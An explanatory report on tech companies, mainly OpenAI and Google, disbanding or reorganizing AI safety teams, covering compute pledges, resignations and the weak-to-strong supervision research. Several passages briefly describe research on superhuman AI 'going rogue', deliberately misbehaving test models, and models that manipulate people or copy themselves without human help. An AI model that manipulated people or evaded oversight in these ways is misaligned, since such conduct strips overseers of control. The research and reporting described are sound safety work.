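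Google had begun to spread the reviews across the company before it broke up the team. In 2023 it was building them into its general system for managing business risks and extending the work across departments. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, already had a specialized review process. Google argued that spreading out the reviews would let it handle many more generative AI projects, all of which now had to go through an AI Principles review.

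In January 2024, Wired reported that Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team. That April, in a note to employees titled *Building for our AI future*, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that Google had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into its central Trust and Safety team. He did not name Responsible Innovation, but the timing and description suggest he meant it. He did not say how many people had moved or mention any dismissals.

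Pichai said the changes would clarify who was responsible at each stage and improve the flow of information between models, products and users. He also said Google was investing more in AI testing within Trust and Safety and standardizing its requirements for launching AI features. He presented the reorganization, which also covered phones and research, as a way to simplify decisions and work faster. Like Microsoft, Google wanted to work faster and to position its safety staff better.

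At Google, though, the reviewers who moved went to Trust and Safety, a central team, so they kept some independence from the product groups whose launches they reviewed. But a department that concentrates on testing may pay less attention to the earlier question of whether Google should build a product at all. Even if a test shows that an image generator rarely produces a realistic face, someone still has to decide whether that is rare enough.

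Google still reviews its products before launch. Google (2026) describes expert reviews that check whether AI launches meet its responsibility standards and have adequate safeguards against the risks. It is much less clear whether today's reviewers could hold back a major model for as long as Google held back Imagen.

In the same 2024 note, Pichai announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, to be closer to where the company builds its models. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google planned to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into the global affairs organization, closer to its lobbying and policy work.

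The team works on much more than bias. Darth Sahara (2026) writes in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that its members assess the risks of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It is unclear whether the team includes any of the researchers who joined DeepMind in 2024.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* lists fears about the team's access, its independence and its ability to detect threats. Access matters because testers need early versions of a model and help from the people who built it. Independence is a concern even though the team would no longer answer to the laboratory that develops Gemini, because a department that deals with governments has its own reasons to dislike a report that Google's newest model is dangerous.

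### Which teams the companies absorbed and which they cut

Twitter simply cut its team. Judging by Pichai's note and the continuing reviews, Google absorbed Responsible Innovation, though it is uncertain how many people moved. Microsoft absorbed most of Ethics and Society in October 2022 and cut the rest in March 2023. Between those dates, the case would have looked like absorption, and Montgomery had given an assurance that the team was not going away. Google's 2026 transfer fits neither category for now, because the reports describe a team moving to another department rather than being disbanded.

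## OpenAI's Superalignment team

Unlike the teams at Twitter, Microsoft and Google, which dealt mostly with current or upcoming products, OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on AI much smarter than any person, which did not exist yet. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised a large amount of computing power for the work. It disbanded the team ten months later, in the same week that both its leaders resigned. People still disagree about whether the team ended because its leaders left, or whether they left because OpenAI had denied it the chips it needed.

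### A four-year plan

OpenAI relies on "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to make ChatGPT behave. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), people would not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves, and the company had no other way to keep such a system from "going rogue". OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

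The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems in four years, by July 2027. OpenAI would count them as solved only if its evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and admitted that the effort might fail.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, made aligning superintelligent AI his main research focus and led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that, according to Leike, most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. Closing Superalignment would therefore break up most of OpenAI's pre-July 2023 alignment group. Other staff continued to work on the safety of current models and on problems such as misuse and bias.

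The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. Before trusting such a system, the team would have to do three things:

1. Find a way to train it on tasks that people struggle to judge, for example by having one AI system help to evaluate another.
2. Search the trained system automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
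3. Train some models to misbehave on purpose, and check that the tests catch them.

Leike's earlier team had already hoped to train AI systems to do alignment research, according to AIwire. The deadline and the promised resources came later.

### How a weak model can teach a stronger one

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., December 2023), gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A person could not reliably judge whether the code was safe to run, so their ratings would contain mistakes, and a model trained on those ratings might learn the mistakes too.

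Nobody could test this directly without a superhuman system. Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the person and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained the small model on questions with correct answers. It then answered a new set of questions and got some of them wrong.
2. They trained the large model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones, and tested it.
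3. They trained the large model separately on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a good teacher.

The large model might simply learn to imitate the small one. But it had already picked up a great deal from its general training, so even flawed answers might be enough to bring out what it knew. The researchers measured this with the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (score of the large model with the weak teacher − score of the small model) ÷ (score of the large model with correct answers − score of the small model)

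Suppose, for example, that the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, and the large model gets 90% right after training on correct answers. The gap is 30 points. If the large model gets 75% right after training on the small model's answers, it has recovered 15 of those points, for a PGR of 0.5. If it copied the small model perfectly, it would score 60%, for a PGR of 0. A better training method might raise its score to 84%, for a PGR of 0.8. Even then, it would get 16% of the questions wrong, compared with 10% after training on correct answers.

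The real results on language tasks were similar. When a model at about the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, taught GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. The researchers then changed the training to reward confident predictions, which made it easier for GPT-4 to keep its own answer when its teacher was wrong. With this change, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

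Burns and colleagues also tried chess puzzles and predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer. The large model again did better than its teacher, but the results for ChatGPT's answers were particularly poor. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI uses such predictions to train ChatGPT. No single improvement worked on all three kinds of task. The researchers concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work badly for superhuman models without improvement, and they described their own methods as proofs of concept.

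"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also gave two reasons why supervising a superhuman model might be harder than supervising GPT-4 in the experiment. First, a future system may be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make it easy for the system to copy human errors. GPT-4 had less reason to have learned the habits of a small language model. Second, GPT-4 had read a huge amount of text by people who could do the tasks in the experiment. No such text exists for tasks that no person can do, so a superhuman model's knowledge of them may be harder to bring out.

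The paper doesn't help much in judging whether the team had enough computing power. It lists as an advantage that other researchers could repeat the experiment with any pair of models, without access to the most expensive ones. An automated researcher working at vast scale would need far more chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source familiar with the team who said that a shortage of computing power had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

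### Five days in May 2024

By the spring of 2024 only one of the team's two leaders was still running it. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing and left the board. He remained an employee but never came back to work. According to some reports, he led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to the team's work after November.

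On Tuesday, 14 May, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. In his statement, he endorsed the company's leaders and did not give safety as his reason for leaving (Fortune, 2024).

On Wednesday, 15 May, Leike posted only the words "I resigned", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Kahn dates the resignation to Friday, when Leike explained it.

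On Friday, 17 May, Leike wrote in a series of posts that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

The team's end became public the same day. After Leike resigned, OpenAI had told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Kahn puts the team at about 25 people. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to meet its safety goals. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) adds that OpenAI said the change had begun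 "weeks ago".

John Schulman, another co-founder, would now lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to a Wired report summarized in Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024). Replying to Leike, Altman wrote "he's right we have a lot more to do" and promised a longer post.

On Saturday, 18 May, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a longer reply, signed "Sam and Greg". A forum post, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, reproduces it in full. Brockman and Altman thanked Leike and defended the company's record, citing its work to release GPT-4 safely and its Preparedness Framework. They expected future systems to act on users' behalf and wrote that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of foundational work. They were not sure when OpenAI would meet its safety standard for releasing them, and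 said a delay would be acceptable.

Altman and Brockman's reply was conciliatory, but it did not address Leike's most specific complaint, which was about computing power. They also did not mention the 20% promise or the end of the team. They said OpenAI would keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales", which would allow for work on superintelligence without committing the company to any particular amount.

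They also called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and wrote that empirical understanding could guide the company. Kahn took this as a sign that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. However, the weak-to-strong paper was also empirical, since it reported experiments on models OpenAI already had. The dispute is easier to understand as one about whether experiments should help with models about to come out or models that might exist years later.

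Schulman, whom OpenAI had chosen to continue the work, left within about three months of the reorganization. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, lists him among the safety researchers who had left the company by late August, along with Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who were among the main contributors to the weak-to-strong paper.

### What "20%" meant

OpenAI worded its promise of computing power, or "compute", in two ways in its announcement. In the opening paragraph, the company wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence.

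Both versions contain the words "to date", which limit the promise to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Some later accounts omitted this limit. The South China Morning Post wrote that the company was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". Lawfare, a website about law and national security, described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. A reader of either could easily think the pledge also covered chips OpenAI had not bought yet.

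The amount is uncertain even with the limit. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate it. The promise could mean 20% a year for four years, or 5% a year. It could also mean 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

An invented example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had 100 identical chips in the first year and doubled the number every year, to 200, 400 and then 800. The table shows how many chips alignment research would get under each reading. The last column adds up the years, so one chip used for four years counts as four.

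| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 chips in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 chips in every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% of the 2023 chips, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of the chips OpenAI has in each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The most generous reading of the promise gives alignment research 15 times as much compute as the least generous. If a company grew at this speed, a fifth of its 2023 chips would be only 2.5% of what it had by the fourth year. Whether the promise refers to 2023 compute or later compute therefore makes a large difference over the four years.

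Whether the team was promised a fifth of the 2023 chips or a fifth of the current chips matters less for the ten months in which it existed, because in the first year of the example both are the same 20 chips. The schedule matters much more, because depending on it, the team could have expected anything from 1 chip to 20.

It is hard to believe that OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, because it closed the team in the first. If that was the plan, OpenAI had not broken its promise by May 2024. Such a schedule would have made some sense, since the heaviest computing was to come after the team had built its automated researcher.

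The longer version of the promise also does not specify who would get the compute. OpenAI pledged it to the problem and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so the company could argue that chips used by other groups for similar research should count toward the pledge. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

### What the team received

Leike took OpenAI's promise of compute seriously, writing in July 2023 that "20% of compute is not a small amount", AIwire reports. Ten months later, he complained of a compute shortage.

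Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. That narrower base for the promise excludes compute secured later, so OpenAI's later growth can't explain the shortfall. A schedule of 5% a year might explain part of it, because the sources did not give the exact share the team received.

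OpenAI set each group's compute budget every quarter, and Superalignment's budget was far below the promised level. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but the sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

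Kahn does not report how often OpenAI refused such requests from other teams. Chips may have been scarce for everyone, and then the refusals would not prove that the leaders had singled out safety research. But a promise of a fixed share is most useful when chips are scarce, and it was not protecting Superalignment if the team had to compete for them like any other group.

The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Some may also have been angry that OpenAI had disbanded the team. Still, Leike had made the same complaint under his own name, which makes theirs harder to dismiss.

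A more precise figure appeared in April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarizes it. According to Tech Brew, the magazine found that Superalignment got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Older chips are generally slower, so if the figure counts chips, the team's share of the computing power was even smaller.

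The figure's meaning also depends on which total it is a percentage of. If it refers to OpenAI's compute in early 2024, and the company had doubled its compute since the promise, the team would have had the equivalent of 2% to 4% of the 2023 amount. That would be far short of 20% and slightly short even of 5%, so it would be consistent with the promise only if the schedule left most of the compute until the end.

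Tech Brew doesn't say where the New Yorker got the number. The New Yorker's investigation drew on memos compiled by Sutskever, who could have known the team's early budgets, and on notes by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI before the team existed. Some of the New Yorker's sources may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent. Together they make it very likely that the team received much less than most readers of OpenAI's announcement would have expected, but they are weaker evidence for the exact share.

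### Why the team ended

The order of events in May suggests that the team ended because it lost its leaders. OpenAI told the staff about the decision to disband the team after Leike resigned, and Lawfare notes that the team was gone almost as soon as he and Sutskever left. Losing Sutskever may have been especially damaging because, according to Kahn's sources, he was the only member with enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for the team's compute.

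The resignations may have made this a convenient time for OpenAI to end the team, but they did not force it to. OpenAI gave Schulman, a senior researcher, responsibility for much of the same subject. It could have put him in charge of Superalignment and kept the other 25 or so people together.

OpenAI's own account also counts against this explanation. If the integration began "weeks ago", it began before Sutskever or Leike announced his resignation. But the company may have expected them to leave, since Sutskever had been absent for months and Leike had long disagreed with the company's leaders. OpenAI also had a reason to describe the change as already under way, because a planned reorganization sounds better than a collapse. And the staff apparently only learned that their team was ending after Leike resigned, so whatever began weeks earlier may have been a smaller change.

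The other explanation, that the leaders left because OpenAI gave the team too little compute, fits Leike well. He cited the shortage himself, and five of Kahn's sources supported him, saying that the problems got worse after the fight over Altman's job in November 2023. A sixth said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different causes. A shortage that began in the summer of 2023 can't have been a punishment for Sutskever's vote that November, and would suggest that OpenAI never budgeted for the compute it had promised.

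This explanation fits Sutskever much less well. He had not directed the team for about six months, and he had tried to remove a chief executive who was now back in charge. Those facts could account for his departure even if the team had received all the chips it asked for. His friendly farewell is not strong evidence that he was satisfied, because Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said OpenAI had never done so, he had not known about the clause, and the company was changing its paperwork. Kahn does not say whether Sutskever or Leike signed such an agreement.

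The Decoder raises the possibility that AGI is further away than people had thought, which would make research on controlling it less urgent. Schulman's appointment makes this an unlikely motive, because he had recently said that AGI might be possible in two to three years.

The evidence isn't enough to support Lawfare's harsher explanation, that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. A company can spend heavily on testing its next model for dangerous abilities and still give little to research on systems that may be years away, and Altman and Brockman's reply is consistent with that choice. Tech Brew reports that Altman said in the New Yorker's 2026 investigation that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety. The remark doesn't establish what he thought in May 2024, but it makes Leike's account of a long disagreement about priorities more believable.

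The most likely sequence is that OpenAI's leaders gave the team less compute than Leike thought the work needed, he left over this disagreement, and they chose not to keep the team going under someone else. Sutskever's break with Altman probably weakened the team, but it had separate causes. The case complicates an argument, which Axios attributes to critics of such reorganizations, that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work the resources it needs. Superalignment was a dedicated team led by a co-founder, with a public promise of compute, but it still depended every quarter on executives who could refuse its requests.

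## OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams

The next two teams that OpenAI disbanded were small and advised the company instead of building models. AGI Readiness, which ended in October 2024, advised executives and the board on how ready OpenAI and the rest of the world were for much more capable AI. Mission Alignment, which ended in early 2026, worked on the company's mission and people's understanding of it, and took over some of AGI Readiness's projects. Press reports often described both closures as further cuts to technical safety work, which is partly right for AGI Readiness but mostly wrong for Mission Alignment.

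### What AGI Readiness did

Miles Brundage joined OpenAI as a policy researcher, later ran its policy research, and ended his six years there as senior advisor for AGI readiness. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he distinguishes OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. He disliked the term AGI because it suggests a single threshold. His team had been working on a scale of levels to replace it.

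Brundage credits the two teams he led, Policy Research and then AGI Readiness, with starting OpenAI's external "red teaming" program, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and with leading the work on the company's first several system cards. Other staff studied the regulation of advanced AI, the effects of AI agents, and "compute governance" (governing AI by controlling computing hardware). He doesn't say which team did what, so some of the most practical work may date from before AGI Readiness existed.

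His job had also narrowed. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes a move from working on safety testing methods and current governance questions to focusing only on a possible superhuman AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired senior policy staff from outside, including Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative.

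The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* describes the AGI Readiness team as responsible for developing safeguards around advanced AI. That description fits the red teaming better than Brundage's 2024 job, which was to give advice. Nothing in his account suggests that the team could delay a release.

### Why Brundage left

On 23 October 2024, Brundage announced that he would leave OpenAI that Friday. He gave several reasons and wrote that it was hard to say which mattered most.

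Brundage left partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people examined its publications from different angles, that he could not publish on every topic he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits and had helped write OpenAI's rules on publishing, but he said that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also lacked time for research he considered important.

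He also wanted to be more independent. He was sure that working at OpenAI had biased him to some extent, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake. Working there also made his warnings less convincing, because when someone at an AI company says that AI is improving fast and governments must act, it can sound like an advertisement for the company's products.

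Finally, he felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board a good deal about where OpenAI fell short, and he thought he could do more to help the world prepare for AGI from outside the company.

The most quoted line of Brundage's post is that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He added that the world wasn't ready either, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute his view of the company. He distinguished being ready from being on track to be ready in time, but did not say that OpenAI was on track. He thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

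Some observers suspected that Brundage was being diplomatic. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes a commenter who argued that he would surely have new advice in future, so if he had finished advising OpenAI's leaders, he must have concluded that they weren't listening. The newsletter also points to the timing of his departure, when OpenAI was reportedly planning to become a for-profit company. Its nonprofit status had been part of what attracted him. But he had also worried when OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and then came round to the idea.

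Meyer suggests that Brundage had a more ordinary motive for leaving. Early employees of fast-growing companies often lose parts of their jobs to senior people hired later, and Brundage had just lost his economics researchers to a new chief economist. Meyer thinks this may have finally prompted him to leave, but offers no direct evidence, and Brundage did not immediately respond to his questions.

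The farewell post's mild tone doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. A contented employee would write that way, but so would a worried one who wanted other safety-minded people to keep joining OpenAI, a possibility Obsolete raises. Brundage did encourage people to work there. In his message to colleagues, he also told them that they had an obligation to speak up and that OpenAI would make bad decisions if it gave in to groupthink. Altman and Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, were among those who commented on drafts of the public post, so Brundage knew his employer was reading it.

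Brundage's complaint about publishing is probably the most reliable of his reasons, because it is specific and slightly embarrassing to a company he otherwise praised. It is also easy to believe given the rest of his post, where he argued that a race between democracies and autocracies to build advanced AI would make an attack on Taiwan more likely and encourage companies to cut corners on safety. Obsolete lists Altman among the prominent people who think democracies must win that race. Brundage does not say that OpenAI stopped him from publishing this view, but an employee might well have found it awkward to publish.

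### Where the people and projects went

The public learned from Brundage, and not from an OpenAI announcement, that the team was ending. According to Brundage, its parts went in different directions:

- The Economic Research team, led by Pamela Mishkin, would move under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. It had belonged to AGI Readiness until shortly before.
- The other staff would go to "other teams", which he did not name.
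- Some projects would go to Mission Alignment, a team that his colleague Joshua Achiam was building.

In a statement reported in NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company fully supported Brundage's decision to leave and was grateful for his work, but gave no reason for closing the team. OpenAI also offered his next project money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and would have no right to review his work before publication. He had not yet accepted, because the support might make him less independent or make him look that way.

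It is unclear whether the AGI Readiness team ended because its head, Brundage, left. OpenAI had announced Achiam's new role about a month earlier, and the economists had already left the team, so the company was moving related work away from Brundage before he publicly announced he was leaving. But he may have told his managers weeks in advance, and they may have been preparing for his departure.

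Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage on policy research and AGI readiness, left soon afterwards. Her research included tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and whether AI systems could be sentient. She told colleagues that she was glad OpenAI had supported such unusual work, but after Brundage left and the team ended, she no longer saw a place for herself to do it there. Her case shows that a company can offer every member of a team another job and still lose the team's work if none of their new managers wants it.

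Another former colleague, Steven Adler, also left in 2024. *OpenAI再失一名元老！*, a Chinese-language news report by 莊, describes him as the head of research on risky model capabilities. It adds that he and Brundage founded a nonprofit that urges AI laboratories to keep to high safety standards. This claim needs confirming, since the report doesn't name the organization or give a source. Brundage had planned to start or join a nonprofit.

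Some readers of Brundage's blog say he has written much more harshly about OpenAI since he left, and they take this as a sign of why he left. They may be right, but he could also have become more critical because of what the company did later.

Campbell and Adler were part of a much longer turnover among people who had done this kind of research. The newsletter Obsolete looked up everyone credited on four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 who worked at OpenAI when the papers came out, only five were still there in October 2024. Some people may be counted more than once, and five years is a long time at a startup, as Obsolete acknowledges.

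### What Mission Alignment was for

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead the new Mission Alignment team. On the same day, chief technology officer Mira Murati and two senior researchers said they were leaving the company.

The "alignment" in the Mission Alignment team's name referred to the company, not its models. According to Weights & Biases' *More leadership changes at OpenAI*, Achiam was to make sure OpenAI's internal culture and operations matched its mission of building AGI that benefits everyone. For example, if OpenAI sold its best model only to a few very rich customers, the model might follow their instructions perfectly, so a technical alignment researcher would have nothing to fix. Someone working on mission alignment could still ask how the plan benefits all of humanity.

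Other descriptions are more modest. The biography accompanying OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) describes Achiam's job as supporting the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission". Platformer similarly reported that OpenAI created the team to promote its mission. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* reports that when OpenAI closed the team, the company called it "a support function" for helping employees and the public understand the mission and the effects of AI.

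Unlike explaining the mission, making sure that the company keeps to it sometimes requires objecting to the company's plans. OpenAI also had a reason to describe the team as a support function in 2026, because closing one sounds less serious than closing an internal check. It is therefore uncertain how much of its original task the team ever carried out.

Achiam's work included public explanation. After OpenAI announced its corporate restructuring in October 2025, he and Kwon appeared at an OpenAI event to discuss what the change meant. The restructuring also affected the mission statement that his team promoted. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit. Achiam's appearance doesn't show what he had argued inside the company or whether anyone had asked for his view.

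In OpenAI's 2026 recording of the event, Achiam said that as head of Mission Alignment he had also studied how AI might affect international security, how charities could make better use of it, and what new kinds of risk current safety frameworks might not cover. The last of these is close to what AGI Readiness did.

His background helps explain the mixture. He joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and worked on technical safety. Over time he decided that programmers cannot settle some safety questions, because the answers depend on how much risk society will accept. In his view, people have to discuss what they will tolerate, agree on a specification and only then build it into the technology.

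### The closure of Mission Alignment

In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team in recent weeks and transferred all seven employees to other teams. Data Phoenix reported that the team had six or seven people. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the former members were doing similar work in different roles, but the company did not disclose what those roles were. OpenAI described the change as routine reorganization at a fast-moving company.

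The decision to disband the Mission Alignment team could plausibly have been routine. OpenAI already had about 1,700 employees in October 2024, so the team made up less than half a percent of the staff, and the company reorganizes much larger groups. But calling the change routine doesn't explain why OpenAI chose this team, or why, after about 16 months, the mission no longer needed the dedicated team it was given in September 2024. The claim that the team's former members still do similar work is also hard to test, because advice on the company's mission would not normally appear in a system card.

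### A technical team that never was

Several articles attributed technical work to Mission Alignment. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, writes that OpenAI formed the team to keep its AI models safe and aligned, and mentions it together with Superalignment. Data Phoenix includes OpenAI's description of the team as a support function but also credits it with ensuring some aspects of safe and trustworthy AI development. It calls Mission Alignment the second "mission-focused" team to be closed, after Superalignment.

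In August 2026, Calcalist listed teams for AGI readiness and mission alignment among the predecessors of Preparedness, OpenAI's team for testing catastrophic risks. Mission Alignment can't have been a predecessor, because Preparedness already existed in 2023, before Mission Alignment was formed.

The most specific claim comes from a Chinese business news article, *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), which reports that the closure removed Achiam from frontline product safety and ended his right to review new products before launch. The article gives no source for this. OpenAI's published rules assign the review of dangerous capabilities to its Safety Advisory Group, so it is hard to see what right Achiam could have lost unless he sat on that group.

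The name probably caused much of the confusion. OpenAI announced the team four months after disbanding Superalignment and chose a former safety researcher to lead it. OpenAI also had other staff working on technical alignment. A reporter looking for a description of "alignment" at OpenAI could easily have found one of their job advertisements and assumed it described the wrong team.

The closure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI cut its technical alignment research. Counting these seven people as alignment researchers lost in February 2026 would be a mistake.

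The closures matter for advice inside the company. Within about 16 months, OpenAI closed one team that assessed its readiness for AGI and another that, at least at first, was meant to keep its culture in line with its mission. The comparison with Superalignment obscures the most important connection to safety, which is that Brundage had arranged to transfer some of AGI Readiness's projects to Achiam. If those projects were still running in early 2026, they lost their team for the second time. OpenAI has not made clear which projects moved or whether anyone finished them.

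### The chief futurist

Achiam next became chief futurist. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he defines the job as studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI and whatever follows. His one named colleague was Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked for the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies. They planned to publish research and talk to experts in other fields, and Achiam hoped to put out a detailed essay about every two weeks.

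In a paper on international security with Makanju and others, Achiam and Pruet argued that uncertainty about AI's effects is itself dangerous. Some experts expect slow progress and others expect sudden jumps, so governments may prepare for very different futures and misjudge each other.

Another subject was "test-time compute", the computing power that a model uses while it works on an answer. A model that thinks for longer usually gives a better result, but this costs money and occupies chips. Achiam thought that this could affect competition between companies and between countries, since a country with more data centres can get more out of the same model.

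This work concerned the world outside OpenAI, whereas Mission Alignment's original task had been to examine the company itself. Achiam still had some part in the company's decisions. At the event recorded by OpenAI, he said he liked to join discussions about how its technology would appear in the world, "give my two cents" and argue for the public interest. Such advice is a weak form of influence because it depends on colleagues inviting him and choosing to listen.

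In early July 2026, Achiam announced that he would leave on 24 July, less than six months after taking the post. 莊 reports that he gave no particular reason, but that he had long considered leaving, felt the moment was right, and thought he could also work towards safe AGI outside a leading laboratory. OpenAI had not named a successor at the time.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam's exit among departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. It is fair to count him among the safety-minded people who left. According to 莊, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Musk had once called him a jackass during an argument about AI safety, and colleagues gave him a golden jackass statue for standing up for safety. But he was not running a technical safety team when he resigned, and had not run one as head of Mission Alignment.

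### A new team for long-term questions

OpenAI had already arranged for another small team to work on similar questions. In June, Ball (2026) announced that he would join the company on 6 July to lead Strategic Futures, which would help its leaders shape policy on the most advanced AI. He and Achiam therefore overlapped for less than three weeks. OpenAI does not appear to have called the new team a successor to any of the earlier teams.

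Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, says the team wants to study how to change a free society so that people keep their rights and influence once AI can do most things. He argues that rulers have always needed large numbers of people to fight for them, run their offices and pay taxes. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produce the wealth, a government may no longer need the public's consent. People could still vote but have very little power. Ball wants a balance in which no small group can dominate the rest, but he does not conclude that everyone should have unlimited access to powerful AI, because any malicious person could then harm thousands or millions of others.

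This covers part of what Brundage meant by the world's readiness. In 2024 he too wanted to study how to spread control over AI without making AI less safe. Authors also have some freedom on the blog where Ball published his essay, because posts there represent their own views and not the company's. Brundage might have found that freedom useful, depending on how strictly OpenAI reviews the posts.

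The other half of Brundage's old job was to tell the executives and the board where OpenAI itself was not ready. Ball's team also advises the company's leaders, so it could take this on, but Ball did not mention this work in either announcement.

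## OpenAI's Preparedness team

Unlike the two advisory teams, OpenAI's Preparedness team ran tests that directly informed decisions about releasing models. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied this. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because in 2025 OpenAI had already removed the team from its written rules and said that several teams shared its work, so it was unclear how much of the team remained.

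### A team with its own place in the rules

In *AI's DEFCON Team*, Das (2023) reported on 27 October that OpenAI had formed its Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry, who ran a machine-learning centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI announced that the team would study models that could manipulate individuals, hack computers, help to make weapons of mass destruction, or copy themselves and adapt without human help. The team would test models for these dangers and write the company's policy for dealing with them.

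The team also ran a public contest to find dangers it had not thought of, with $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. The winning ideas included tampering with patients' doses of medicine and interfering with radio signals to crash planes. About 70% of entrants emphasized persuasion, such as influencing politics or drawing people into extremism. But OpenAI removed persuasion from its catastrophic-risk rules in 2025 because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

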